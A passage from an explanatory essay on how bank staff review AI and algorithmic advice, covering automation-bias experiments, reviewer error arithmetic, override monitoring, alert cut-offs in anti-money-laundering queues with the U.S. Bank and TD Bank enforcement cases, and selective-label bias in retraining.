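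This is a strong point in favour of the view, because the model must still be explained even when a human makes the decision. But it does not prove that the model made the decision, since Regulation B also requires reasons when an officer decides without a model.

### The SEC's withdrawn proposal

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) went further in July 2023, when it proposed rules for brokers and investment advisers that use technology in their dealings with investors. The proposal covered any algorithm, model or similar method that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs" investment-related behaviour or outcomes, so it included systems that guided an investor's decision without making it.

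The SEC was concerned about conflicts of interest. A trading app might learn that certain prompts make customers trade more often, which earns the broker money but may leave the customers worse off. The customers still place the trades themselves. Under the proposal, the firm would have had to look for such conflicts in each covered technology and determine whether any of them put the firm's interests ahead of investors'. It would then have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect, and disclosing it to customers would not have been enough.

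Industry groups and dissenting commissioners objected that the definition covered far more than AI. The SEC's own release supported this objection, giving the example of a spreadsheet that uses historical correlations to improve recommendations on how to divide money between asset classes. Critics also argued that brokers and advisers already had a duty to act in their clients' interests, that disclosure had long been a normal way to handle conflicts, and that the cost of reviewing every tool would discourage firms from offering useful ones.

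The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, together with 13 others, and said it did not intend to finalise them. Brokers and advisers keep their existing duties, so a firm that steers clients towards unsuitable investments can still face enforcement. The withdrawal is evidence that a rule based on influence alone is hard to limit in scope, but it does not show that such influence is harmless, because the SEC did not test that question.

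### Where influence becomes strong enough

The CJEU's phrase "almost all cases" suggests an obvious measure, the share of cases in which the person follows the output. But people can agree with a score without being influenced by it. Suppose officers at two banks both refuse 97 of 100 low-scoring applicants. Each bank then gives the same 100 files, without the score, to comparable officers. A simple measure of influence is

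change due to the score = refusals with the score shown − refusals without it.

If officers at the first bank would refuse 94 applicants without the score, the difference is only three. If officers at the second would refuse 60, the score changed the outcome for at least 37 applicants. Officers at both banks follow the score equally often, but it changes many of their decisions only at the second bank.

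The follow rate is still useful because courts and customers can observe it more easily than what officers would have done without the score. A very high rate is also a good reason for a bank to run the comparison. The bank should examine refusals and approvals separately, because a low score may nearly always lead to refusal while a high one only leads to further review.

A spreadsheet can have as much influence as a complex model. Suppose a bank refuses any applicant whose debt payments exceed 45 per cent of income, and an officer calculates the ratio in a spreadsheet. The result settles the outcome for everyone above the limit. Calculating the ratio automatically is arguably profiling, so a literal reading of the SCHUFA test might cover the spreadsheet if an outside firm supplied the ratio.

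Legislators have tried to prevent this with exclusions. Colorado's definition, for example, excludes calculators and databases. California's also excludes spreadsheets, but only if they do not replace human decision-making. That condition is sensible, because a spreadsheet with a hidden scoring formula can do the same work as a purchased model. With the 45 per cent limit, however, the officer can see the whole calculation and the bank's managers chose the limit themselves, so the refusal is easy to explain and the people responsible for the policy are easy to identify.

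The breadth of a test matters more when the test triggers heavier duties. Regulation B already requires banks to give reasons for a refusal based on the debt ratio, which costs them little. Prohibiting the spreadsheet unless an exception applies, or reviewing it for conflicts as the SEC proposed, would cost much more and do little to protect the applicant. A low threshold therefore suits duties to inform and explain, while heavier duties need evidence that the output changes outcomes and that the person signing cannot readily check it.

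## Whether reviewers catch wrong advice

A loan officer may be free to reject a score and still miss the cases in which it is wrong. Three quantities determine how many errors remain after review. Let e be the share of cases with wrong advice, a the chance that a reviewer adopts wrong advice, and o the chance that a reviewer overturns right advice. Then

final error rate = e × a + (1 − e) × o.

The first term covers the wrong advice that reviewers let through, and the second covers the errors they introduce. A bank should compare the total with u, the error rate of the same staff on the same cases without any advice. The formula assumes a yes-or-no decision, where rejecting wrong advice always gives the right answer. An officer who also sets the loan amount can reject a wrong figure and choose another wrong one.

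### An example with 10,000 credit files

Suppose a bank's officers review 10,000 credit files, and the system's advice is wrong on 5 per cent of them. The officers follow wrong advice 60 per cent of the time and reject correct advice 2 per cent of the time. They therefore make 300 errors on the 500 files with wrong advice and 190 on the other 9,500, for a total of 490. If the same officers got 8 per cent of the files wrong without the system, they would make 800 errors.

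The advice clearly helps the officers, but they hardly improve on it. If the bank had followed every recommendation automatically, it would have made 500 errors, only ten more than with review, because the officers corrected 200 mistakes and introduced 190. If they had overridden 3 per cent of the correct recommendations instead of 2, the bank would have made 585 errors, 85 more than without review.

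Advice that reduces errors overall can still increase them for one group. Suppose 1,000 of the files belong to people who recently moved to the country, and the advice on them is wrong 20 per cent of the time because these applicants have short credit histories. If the officers treat these files like the others, their error rate is 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.02, or 13.6 per cent. If they would get 8 per cent wrong unaided, the advice causes 56 extra errors in this group while preventing 310 across the whole bank. With these values of a and o and the same unaided error rate, advice increases errors in any group where it is wrong more than about 10 per cent of the time.

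Not every adopted error is automation bias, because an officer who accepts wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone.

### Three recent experiments

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the suggestions by hand, so they knew which ones were wrong. Each worker checked ten tables. The analysis covers the last seven, four of which came with a wrong suggestion.

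The workers corrected 82 per cent of the misspelt or invented figures and about 77 per cent of the figures from the wrong year or emissions category. They corrected only 31 per cent of the errors when they had to understand the reporting rules to see the mistake. In the formula, a was 18 per cent for the easiest type of error and 69 per cent for the hardest. Correct advice could also look wrong, and 79 per cent of the workers rejected a correct suggestion for one table that required them to know about two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity.

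Half the workers had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, and they rejected fewer suggestions than the other half. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cite this result in the *International AI Safety Report* as evidence of automation bias. But the extra work led these workers to accept more correct suggestions as well as more wrong ones. Their accuracy was 68 per cent, against 66 per cent for the other half, and the difference disappeared in a statistical model that accounted for the workers' characteristics.

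This trade-off could work better in a bank than in the experiment, because most of the AI advice that bank staff receive is right. In the credit-file example, raising a from 60 to 70 per cent adds 50 errors, while lowering o from 2 to 1 per cent removes 95. Asking officers to justify an override might therefore reduce errors overall, even if it discourages some good overrides. The trade-off would be a bad one where one type of error does much more harm than the other, as when an investigator can either miss a money launderer or send a needless request for invoices.

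Beck and colleagues also found that workers with a favourable view of AI missed more errors, and that a small bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no clear difference. The study had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so the researchers could not tell whether workers missed errors because of automation bias or because the task was difficult.

A study of pathologists comes closer to doing so, because each expert judged the same images with and without AI. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, and to repeat the task two weeks later with estimates from a working AI model. With the AI, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with a ten-second countdown.

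Rosbach and colleagues also looked at a threshold of 25 per cent tumour cells, which a sample must reach for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI, an expert whose own estimate had been on the right side of the threshold followed the AI to the wrong side. In 29, the expert followed it from the wrong side to the right one. Although the estimates became more accurate on average, the switches across the threshold introduced slightly more errors than they corrected. The same could happen at a lender that approves everyone above a fixed score, since a small change in an officer's estimate changes the decision only near that score.

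The 38 cases are about 7 per cent of all assessments. The value of *a* must be higher, because it is calculated only from the assessments in which the AI was wrong. But some experts might have changed their minds after two weeks anyway, and no group repeated the task without AI, so we don't know how often this happens.

The third experiment compares people with different training. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university. Participants classified pictures of aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then received advice that the researchers attributed to either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

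On the easier rounds, where people could check the answer against a guide, cadets changed their answer to follow wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. These are percentages of trials with both right and wrong advice. For trials with wrong advice alone, Kahn and colleagues estimated the chance of following it at 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

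Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, so the cadets' resistance to bad advice did not help them accept good advice. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain this resistance but cannot prove it, because the cadets also took the test three years after the public, knew more about AI, and did much better in the practice rounds. The cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing, but the description hardly affected the public. A bank could tell its reviewers how well a model performs on each type of case.

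### Experts on their own work

The online workers and the young members of the public were not doing their own jobs, and their mistakes had little consequence for them. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) argue in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* that this explains many of the findings of automation bias. Of the studies they reviewed, nine found such bias, and the four that did not had all tested experts on tasks from their own work. Most of the nine had used crowd workers or given experts tasks they would not normally do. Where studies did find bias among experts on realistic tasks, the evidence was much weaker.

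Research on other professions gives some support to this view. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites several studies of actual practice in which people often overrode algorithmic recommendations. In a randomised experiment in college admissions, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, 2026) found that arbitrary differences in an algorithm's predictions had little effect on the experts' decisions.

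But experts who ignore advice are not necessarily catching its mistakes. If they ignore it completely, their error rate is u, and the bank has paid for a system that does not affect their decisions. This may have happened at a large bank that Carter and Hersh studied in 2020. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) reports that most of the bank's managers did not change their beliefs when they saw an algorithm's insights about loans. To show that experts review well, a study has to find that they reject wrong advice more often than right advice.

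The pathologists were experts doing a routine task, but AI still led them to make some new errors. Those with more years of experience relied on it less. Expertise therefore probably makes reviewers less likely to accept wrong advice, but doesn't eliminate the risk. A bank that staffs its triage team with new recruits should not expect them to do as well as the specialists in this study.

### Fraud analysts, loan officers and financial advisers

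Few studies test people who work in finance, and most of those are very small or do not measure a and o separately. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with three professional fraud analysts. The analysts reviewed real payments to an online retailer that were hard for a model to classify, 500 with each version of the screen.

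| Result | Payment data only | Data and the model's risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 76.6% | 82.2% |
| Frauds caught | 48.6% | 49.3% |
| Legitimate payments wrongly treated as fraud | 18.7% | 12.0% |
| Payments escalated to a senior analyst | 5.9% | 2.2% |
| Average time per payment | 79 seconds | 51 seconds |

The analysts were faster and more accurate with the score, but they still missed about half the frauds. Almost all the improvement in accuracy came from blocking fewer legitimate payments, and the estimated loss of revenue barely changed. The analysts worked without the score first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. They saw a risk score rather than a recommendation to accept or reject, so it is hard to say when the advice was wrong.

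The same three analysts had taken part in an earlier experiment, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), with a very different result. According to Amarasinghe and colleagues, the score made them faster but much less accurate. Half the payments there were fraudulent, compared with 15 per cent in the later experiment, and the analysts could not escalate a doubtful payment. In another fraud study, *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (2019), four analysts at the Dutch bank Rabobank rated how useful they found a tool, which does not show whether they catch errors.

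Researchers have paid more attention to loan officers. Tian Lu told ASU News that the gains in the experiment on critical evaluation described earlier came from a fairly small number of cases in which officers corrected the algorithm's mistakes. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. Officers who could see the main reasons behind the algorithm's output did not disagree much more often, but they were better at choosing when to override it. They wrongly refused fewer applicants without approving significantly more loans that went bad.

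In a field experiment at an Asian microloan company, Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* found that evaluators made better decisions when they had both a large amount of information and machine-generated explanations. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), a pilot study of peer-to-peer lending, found that participants followed correct recommendations significantly more often than incorrect ones. Both results suggest that people can, to some extent, tell good lending advice from bad.

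*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), a study with a large European savings bank, found that giving bankers the final say over AI-generated investment advice did not reduce its quality. This is reassuring about harmful overrides, but average quality would also stay the same if the bankers corrected some bad advice and spoiled about as much good advice, like the officers in the credit-file example.

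Researchers have registered trials that address the question more directly. In *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, Su (2025) plans to give some loan officers at a commercial bank an AI assistant and examine when they follow its accurate and inaccurate assessments. *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction* (Hoong and Dreyfuss, 2025) describes an experiment that adapts AI signals to each loan underwriter's past decisions. None of these studies covers money-laundering investigators, who seldom find out whether an alert they closed should have led to a report and so have fewer chances to learn from their mistakes.

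### What a low override rate can mean

Without such experiments, a bank may look at its override rate, which it can easily calculate from its records. Suppose two banks each review 10,000 files, and officers at both override 2 per cent of the recommendations.

| | First bank | Second bank |
|---|---|---|
| Files with wrong advice | 200 | 1,000 |
| Wrong advice that officers correct | 180 | 150 |
| Right advice that officers overturn | 20 | 50 |
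| Total overrides | 200 | 200 |
| Errors after review | 40 | 900 |

Suppose two banks have the same low override rate. One has good advice and attentive officers. The other has poor advice, and its officers accept 85 per cent of the mistakes. Managers who see only the override rate cannot tell the banks apart. A high rate is also ambiguous, since it may come from bad advice or from officers who distrust good advice.

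Improving the system can also make reviewers less attentive. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a model in which people have less reason to make an effort as the AI gets better, so a person working with a good algorithm can do worse than one working with a weaker algorithm. An experiment in the paper, in which 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 CVs, found that better AI can reduce human effort. In the credit-file example, suppose the bank improves its model so that only 300 files have wrong advice instead of 500. If the officers then stop checking and accept all 300 mistakes, the bank lets through as much wrong advice as before. It gains because the officers no longer overturn right advice, but it is still paying for a review that catches no mistakes.

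Later outcomes only partly separate these possibilities, because a lender learns whether the borrowers it approved repaid, but not whether the applicants it refused would have.

### Recording a judgement before the advice appears

A bank can learn more by asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the advice. For example, the investigator handling the furniture importer's alert would read the payments and the customer file, decide what to do, and only then see the score and the summary. If somebody later establishes the right answer, the bank can count how often the advice improved decisions and how often it made them worse. The bank can also use the first judgements to estimate u.

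That estimate needs updating because staff may lose skills they no longer practise. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which, three months after AI was introduced, doctors had become about 6 per cent worse at detecting tumours without it. Staff might slow such a decline by regularly judging some cases without AI.

Forming a view before seeing the AI's recommendation may also improve the decision. Ziadeh and Knoche conclude from several studies that people who do this use AI more appropriately and decide more accurately, while people who see the recommendation first rely on it more. Researchers often use this two-stage arrangement, as *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) does with loan applications.

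Having reviewers judge a case before they see the advice does not remove the problem. The cadets and the public in the aircraft experiment answered first, and some still switched to wrong advice. Many others kept a wrong answer when the advice was right, perhaps because they were confident in their answer. The first judgement also takes time, and a reviewer who knows that advice is coming may rush it. A bank could limit the extra time by requiring a first judgement only on a random sample of cases. But reviewers may be more careful on those cases than when the advice is on the screen from the start, so the sample could understate how often they accept wrong advice.

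### Planting known errors

Another way to measure a is to give reviewers some cases with deliberately wrong advice. Bengio and colleagues mention such "reliance drills" as one proposal for monitoring over-reliance. A bank might take 50 old alerts whose answers experienced investigators agree on, attach a misleading summary to each, and mix them into the queue. If the team accepts 30 of the 50, the estimate of a is 60 per cent, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. This is enough to detect a serious problem in the team, but five planted cases per investigator would be too few to judge any one of them reliably.

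If a bank tests its reviewers by planting only mistyped figures, the result could overstate how well they catch other errors. Workers in Beck and colleagues' study were more than twice as good at spotting mistyped figures as at spotting errors that required knowledge of the rules. The planted cases should therefore resemble mistakes the system actually makes, including true but misleading summaries like the importer's.

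Planted errors must also be rare. The two experiments with the same fraud analysts suggest that people may behave differently when a test contains far more fraud than their normal work, although the experiments differed in other ways too. If staff come to expect traps, they may start to overturn good advice, and even a small rise in o adds many errors when most advice is right. The bank also has to remove the planted cases before they lead to a real refusal or a report about a real customer.

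### Monitoring overrides by reviewer and case type

Override rates are more useful when a bank breaks them down by group. In the credit-file example, officers would override 9.6 per cent of the recommendations for recent arrivals and about 3.3 per cent of the rest, only because the advice for recent arrivals is worse. If the rate for recent arrivals were also 3.3 per cent, and o were still 2 per cent, the officers would be accepting more than 90 per cent of the wrong advice about them. To calculate this, the bank needs an estimate of e for each group, which it could get by having a second team read a random sample of files in full without seeing the advice.

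Comparing reviewers is fair only if they get similar cases. Chen and colleagues report that the small-business lender in Zhejiang assigns applications to its loan officers at random, so its officers can be compared. Where senior staff get the difficult cases, they may override the AI more often only because its advice on those cases is worse.

The bank should also check whom the overrides affect. *Man and machine* cites Stevenson and Doleac, who studied sentencing and found that age, marital status, employment and race all predicted departures from algorithmic advice. A lender with a similar pattern could discriminate through its overrides even if its model were fair.

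Managers should be careful about turning any of these rates into a target. An officer who must override at least 3 per cent of recommendations can meet the target by overturning a few correct ones. It would be better to assess a sample of each officer's overrides and a sample of the recommendations they accepted.

### Protecting review time

Reviewers seem to rely more on the advice when they are short of time. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate). An expert who first said 20 per cent, saw an AI estimate of 40 and settled on 30 would score 0.5. The average was 0.48 without a time limit and 0.54 with an on-screen countdown. The share of assessments that went from right to wrong stayed at about 7 per cent, but the average size of the mistakes rose from 19 to 28 percentage points. The effect in a bank could be smaller or larger,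 because a long queue may affect reviewers differently from a countdown.

Evidence from lending suggests that workload matters too. Chen and colleagues found that the Zhejiang loan officers improved less on the profit from the AI's recommendations at peak hours and on working days around national holidays, which the researchers used as signs of mental fatigue. The effect of fatigue grew stronger after July 2024, when the lender began explicitly considering loan quality in officers' evaluations, so this added accountability did not solve the problem.

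A bank can protect review time by limiting the number of cases per shift, or by letting the queue grow at busy times instead of speeding up reviews. However, in Beck and colleagues' statistical model, workers who spent longer on the task rejected more correct suggestions as well as missing fewer errors. On average, workers spent about as long on wrong suggestions (54 seconds) as on right ones (55 seconds).

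## What happens to the cases a system does not show

Better training and more time help reviewers only with the cases they open. The furniture importer's alert ranked 140th on a day when the team reviewed about 150. If it had ranked 160th, the investigator's skill and freedom to override would have made no difference, because nobody would have opened the alert.

### How limited staff create a cut-off

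Unless a bank's policy fixes a cut-off, it depends on how many alerts the team can review that day. The team may review an alert with a score of 58 on Tuesday but not one with the same score on Wednesday, when two investigators are on holiday.

Analysts may not get to unopened alerts later, even if the bank carries them over. The alert that ranked 160th is ranked the next day against 400 new ones, and on a typical day about 160 of these rank above it. It can stay in the queue unread for months.

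Some systems are designed to show only a limited number of cases. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a card-fraud system that raises a small, fixed number of alerts each day. At the Singapore bank OCBC, a model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week for signs that a customer is a money mule, someone whose account receives and passes on criminal money. Analysts can investigate about 100 of them, according to *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The bank set the cut-off for alerts at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, which gave the best balance of accuracy and coverage on one statistical measure. A lower cut-off would have produced more alerts than the analysts could handle.

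Automatic closure also creates a cut-off. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes a language model that can dismiss an alert, mark it for monitoring or escalate it. A dismissed alert may be harder to notice than an unopened one, because the unopened one remains in the backlog.

Other cases drop out before ranking, because a bank's monitoring rules determine which payments raise an alert. In *DOiT*, Hong, Lim and Kim (2026) tested ranking models on artificial transaction data. In one dataset, a first filter based on features such as transfer size and number of counterparties let through only 448 of the 1,213 accounts involved in laundering. A model that ranked only the accounts that passed the filter would have missed the other 63 per cent, even with a perfect ranking.

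### A productive queue with 200 missed cases

Suppose a bank's software raises 100,000 alerts in a year, and 1,000 of them are truly suspicious. Investigators review the top 4,000. For simplicity, assume they recognise every suspicious case they open.

| | Alerts | Suspicious cases | Share suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 4,000 | 800 | 20% |
| Not reviewed | 96,000 | 200 | about 0.2% |
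| Total | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% |

The bank's managers see only the first row. One review in five leads to a report, so the queue looks productive. The managers can't calculate the share of suspicious cases that the team finds, because they don't know that there are 1,000 such cases.

The results of the review queue can look better while the bank misses more suspicious cases. Suppose the bank halves the team, which now reviews the top 2,000 alerts and finds 600 suspicious cases. The share of reviews that lead to a report, which practitioners call the yield, rises from 20 to 30 per cent, but the number of missed cases doubles to 400.

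*Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) reports a small example of this from simulated data. Combining several models reduced the number of alerts from 72 to 65 and the number of real cases among them from 64 to 59. The share of alerts that were real cases rose from 89 to 91 per cent, but the system missed five more real cases in return for seven fewer reviews.

### Sampling below the cut-off

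An obvious check is to review a random sample of the unseen alerts. Suppose the bank reviews 1,000 of the 96,000 and finds nothing suspicious. If a share p of the unseen alerts is suspicious, the chance that n random ones are all harmless is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, known as the rule of three. With 1,000 clean reviews, p could be as high as 0.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. That would mean about 288 missed cases among the 96,000, more than the 200 that actually exist. About one in eight samples of 1,000 would contain none of those 200.

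The bank would need 5,760 clean reviews (3 × 96,000 / 50) to show that it misses fewer than 50 cases. That is nearly a year and a half of work for a team that reviews 4,000 alerts a year. The reviews would almost certainly not all be clean, since a sample of that size would contain, on average, 12 of the 200 missed cases.

Stratified sampling costs the bank less. The bank divides the unseen alerts into groups and samples some more heavily than others. If the ranking is reasonably good, most of the missed cases should be just below the cut-off. Suppose the bank allocates 1,000 reviews to the groups as follows.

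| Place in the ranking | Alerts | Missed cases | Alerts sampled | Average number of cases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,001 to 10,000 | 6,000 | 150 | 300 | 7.5 |
| 10,001 to 100,000 | 90,000 | 50 | 700 | 0.4 |

The bank would find about eight cases on average by reviewing this sample, compared with two in a simple random sample of the same size. It could also estimate the total number of missed cases about as precisely as it could with 2,000 simple random reviews. Results from the upper group help the bank decide whether to move the cut-off. At a rate of 2.5 per cent, it would need about 40 reviews to find each further case there, compared with five in the current queue.

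Even if all 700 reviews in the lower group are clean, the rule of three still allows for about 386 missed cases there. Stratified sampling therefore helps a bank set its cut-off, but proving that few cases lie far below it would take many more reviews.

The method also works less well if the model puts some suspicious cases near the bottom of the list. The importer's out-of-date file could have had this effect. A bank can sample such weak spots separately, for instance by grouping customers whose files are more than three years old.

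FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes an example of sampling below a cut-off at U.S. Bank. FinCEN, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, is the US Treasury bureau that receives banks' reports of suspicious activity. U.S. Bank's monitoring software ran 22 queries on its transactions, and the bank capped the number of alerts from the six queries that produced the most. From 2007, its investigators also reviewed samples of alerts just below the limits. In November 2011, staff concluded that half of the transactions they had reviewed this way in the previous year had led to a report.

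That result clearly showed that the bank's caps on alerts were too strict. Some employees wanted to review more alerts, but the bank ended the testing in April 2012. The caps let it manage with about 30 investigators when it had more than $340 billion in assets. A later review of limited periods led the bank to file 1,528 late reports on activity that the suppressed alerts would have covered. FinCEN imposed a $185 million penalty on the bank. It also penalised a bank official personally, because subordinates and regulators had warned him that the caps were dangerous.

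### TD Bank's unmonitored transactions

Executives at TD Bank, the US arm of a Canadian group, knew about a case that closely matches U.S. Bank's. According to the US Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which TD admitted as part of its 2024 guilty plea, one executive told an oversight committee that TD, unlike the other bank, did "a lot of analysis" below each threshold. But TD had effectively stopped such testing by the beginning of 2018. Over the next five years, it tested only one of its roughly 40 monitoring rules.

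The TD case concerned monitoring rules and coverage, not AI. TD's software did not screen domestic payments through the automated clearing house (the network US banks use for transfers such as wages and bills), most cheques, transfers between TD accounts, or many other kinds of transaction. The bank began restricting its monitoring as early as 2008, and most of these gaps existed from about 2011. Between January 2018 and April 2024, the software did not screen 92 per cent of transactions by number and 74 per cent by value. These unscreened transactions included both higher-risk and lower-risk ones, and there were more than 14.6 billion of them, worth over $18.3 trillion.

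Some rules that did run were poorly suited to what they monitored. In 2020, TD added Zelle, a service for payments between individuals, to two rules designed for wire transfers. These rules raised an alert if a customer received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. But personal customers could move at most $10,000 through Zelle in 30 days, so it was practically impossible for them to trigger an alert.

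Many people at TD knew about the gaps in its monitoring. Staff proposed rules for clearing-house payments after a risk assessment in 2012, but an executive rejected them. Another employee raised the gap with supervisors in 2019 and again in 2020, without success. Senior leaders of the anti-money-laundering department knew that these payments and most cheques went unmonitored, and the boards of the bank and its parent companies knew of some of the concerns regulators and auditors had raised about monitoring. TD expected every department to keep its budget flat from year to year. It spent less on US anti-money-laundering work in 2021 than in 2018, although the bank's profits rose by about 26 per cent.

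Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD Bank. The bank could have caught them without better monitoring, because branch staff could see some of the activity themselves. One launderer sometimes deposited over a million dollars in cash in a day, and a store manager asked superiors to act. In 2011, TD had switched off several monitoring rules for large cash deposits by businesses, and they stayed off until late 2022.

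FinCEN found that TD Bank had failed to report about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions. The bank agreed to pay $3.1 billion to four US agencies (ABA Banking Journal, *TD Bank agrees to pay $3.1 billion to resolve AML allegations*, 2024), including more than $1.8 billion to settle the criminal case (IRS, *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy*). TD was still working on its controls when it published its results in December 2026 (BNN Bloomberg, *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank*, 2026).

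Even with an excellent yield, an AI ranking of TD's alerts would not have closed the gap, because it could only have ordered alerts from the 8 per cent of transactions that the software screened. Law360's *BofA's $1.2B AML Fine Shows Perils Of Tech Overreliance*, which covers Bank of America's settlement with the US Treasury over money-laundering controls, also addresses oversight of monitoring technology.

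### Learning only from reviewed cases

Missed cases also affect the next version of a model. A ranking model learns from past outcomes, but a bank usually knows the outcome only for cases that somebody reviewed. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes it as pervasive wherever earlier decisions screen people in or out.

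*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains the problem in terms of probabilities. The bank wants to know P(Y = 1 | X), the chance that an alert with features X is suspicious. From its reviewed cases, it can estimate only P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), where D = 1 means that somebody decided to review the alert. The two can differ if the reviewed alerts are unlike the others in ways that X does not capture. For kinds of alert that nobody reviews, the bank has no outcomes from which to estimate either probability.

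In card fraud, some of the missing outcomes arrive later, when customers report payments they did not make, though *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out that some customers rarely check their statements. Money laundering has no direct victim to complain, so it can stay hidden for longer, as *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) notes. Even when a bank reports a customer, it seldom learns promptly whether its suspicion was right, according to *AMLgentex* (2025). The model is therefore trained mostly on investigators' opinions.

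Suppose a model ranks all 2,000 of a bank's alerts about trade payments below the cut-off for review, although 40 of them are suspicious. If the bank counts unreviewed alerts as harmless when it retrains the model, the model learns from 2,000 examples that such payments are safe. If the bank leaves unreviewed alerts out, the model learns nothing about trade payments and has to extrapolate from other kinds of alert. Either way, the team may never open an alert about trade payments, and nothing in the data corrects the mistake.

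OCBC's reviewed cases contained far more mules than non-mules, so the developers added unreviewed customers, labelled as non-mules, until the training data had five non-mules for every mule. Most of these labels are probably right, because mules are rare. But if any of these customers is an undetected mule, the model learns to treat that mule's behaviour as normal. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that undetected mules bias the data.

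Retraining on selected cases can go badly wrong even in a simple setting. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove this with an example that works like a lender with two groups of applicants. Everyone in both groups would repay, but the first model slightly favours the smaller group and accepts only its members. Retraining on these borrowers, who all repay, produces a model with the strongest preference for the smaller group that its design allows. With data on all applicants, retraining would have produced a model that scored the two groups equally.

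This example is a worst case, so it does not show how large the error usually is. Valdrighi and colleagues also propose a remedy that uses the rejected applicants' characteristics and assumes the worst outcome within a plausible range for each. In lending simulations, this performed nearly as well as training on complete data. However, a bank needs a basis for choosing the range, and a very wide one provides little protection.

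*Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) describes fraud models that get no feedback on whether the payments they blocked were really fraudulent. False alarms then enter the training data as confirmed fraud.

Another remedy is to choose some cases at random. Insurers usually investigate the claims with the highest predicted chance of fraud. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) proposes drawing claims at random in proportion to that chance. If three claims have predicted chances of 60, 30 and 10 per cent and the insurer can investigate only one, the usual method always picks the first. The random method picks it 60 per cent of the time, the second 30 per cent and the third 10 per cent.

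In 50 simulated runs of 1,000 investigations each, the usual method kept choosing the same kind of claim and settled on wrong estimates of what predicts fraud. The random method's estimates settled around the right values. Revelas and colleagues have not proved that this always happens. The random method also finds less fraud in the short term if the model is already good. An insurer could limit this drawback by choosing only a small share of its investigations at random. Those randomly chosen cases would also help it estimate how much fraud it misses.

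### Reported gains from machine-learning ranking

OCBC's ranking is one of the few with published results from live use. In its first month, analysts confirmed mules in 89 per cent of the alerts they reviewed, up from 61 per cent under the bank's previous rules. Monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. These figures imply that the number of confirmed mules roughly doubled, from about 129 to 269.

That is a large gain, but it comes from a single month with three analysts, in a study by the bank's own staff. The figures are not entirely consistent, since Zhang and colleagues also give the number of reviews as 100 a week. The analysts could see the score and an AI-written explanation when they confirmed a case, so automation bias may have raised the yield.

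The yield also does not measure how many mules the bank misses. In a test on past data, about one mule in five scored below the cut-off, but the test used only cases that analysts had reviewed, so it left out any mules among the thousands of customers nobody had examined. Zhang and colleagues expect that analysts could review more alerts with only a marginal loss in yield. If so, many of the cases just below the cut-off are also mules, and the high yield partly reflects a shortage of analysts.

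Other reported gains have a similar gap. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review of research on compliance technology, cites a 2020 study of a model at the Norwegian bank DNB. The model reduced manual reviews by 51 per cent and detected 80 per cent of suspicious cases. Whether this is a good trade-off depends on how the bank uses the time it saves. If investigators spend it on lower-ranked alerts, they may find some of the 20 per cent that the model missed.

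A model that is better at one task can also make the queue worse. Hong and colleagues started with a model that ranked 89 suspicious accounts among the first 100. They then used a second model, which analyses the flow of money between accounts, to reorder the list. The second model was better at picking out suspicious transfers, but the number of suspicious accounts among the first 100 fell to 82 or 83, depending on the version.

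The same kind of model improved weaker rankings. On another artificial dataset, it raised the number of suspicious accounts in the first 100 from 68 to 86 or 87. With the strong ranking, reordering helped only when the team had enough staff to review about 3,900 of the 6,057 accounts that had passed the first filter. Hong and colleagues therefore recommend that a bank compare rankings on its own past cases, using the number of reviews it plans to make. Those cases also have selective labels, so adding a random sample of unreviewed accounts would make the comparison fairer.

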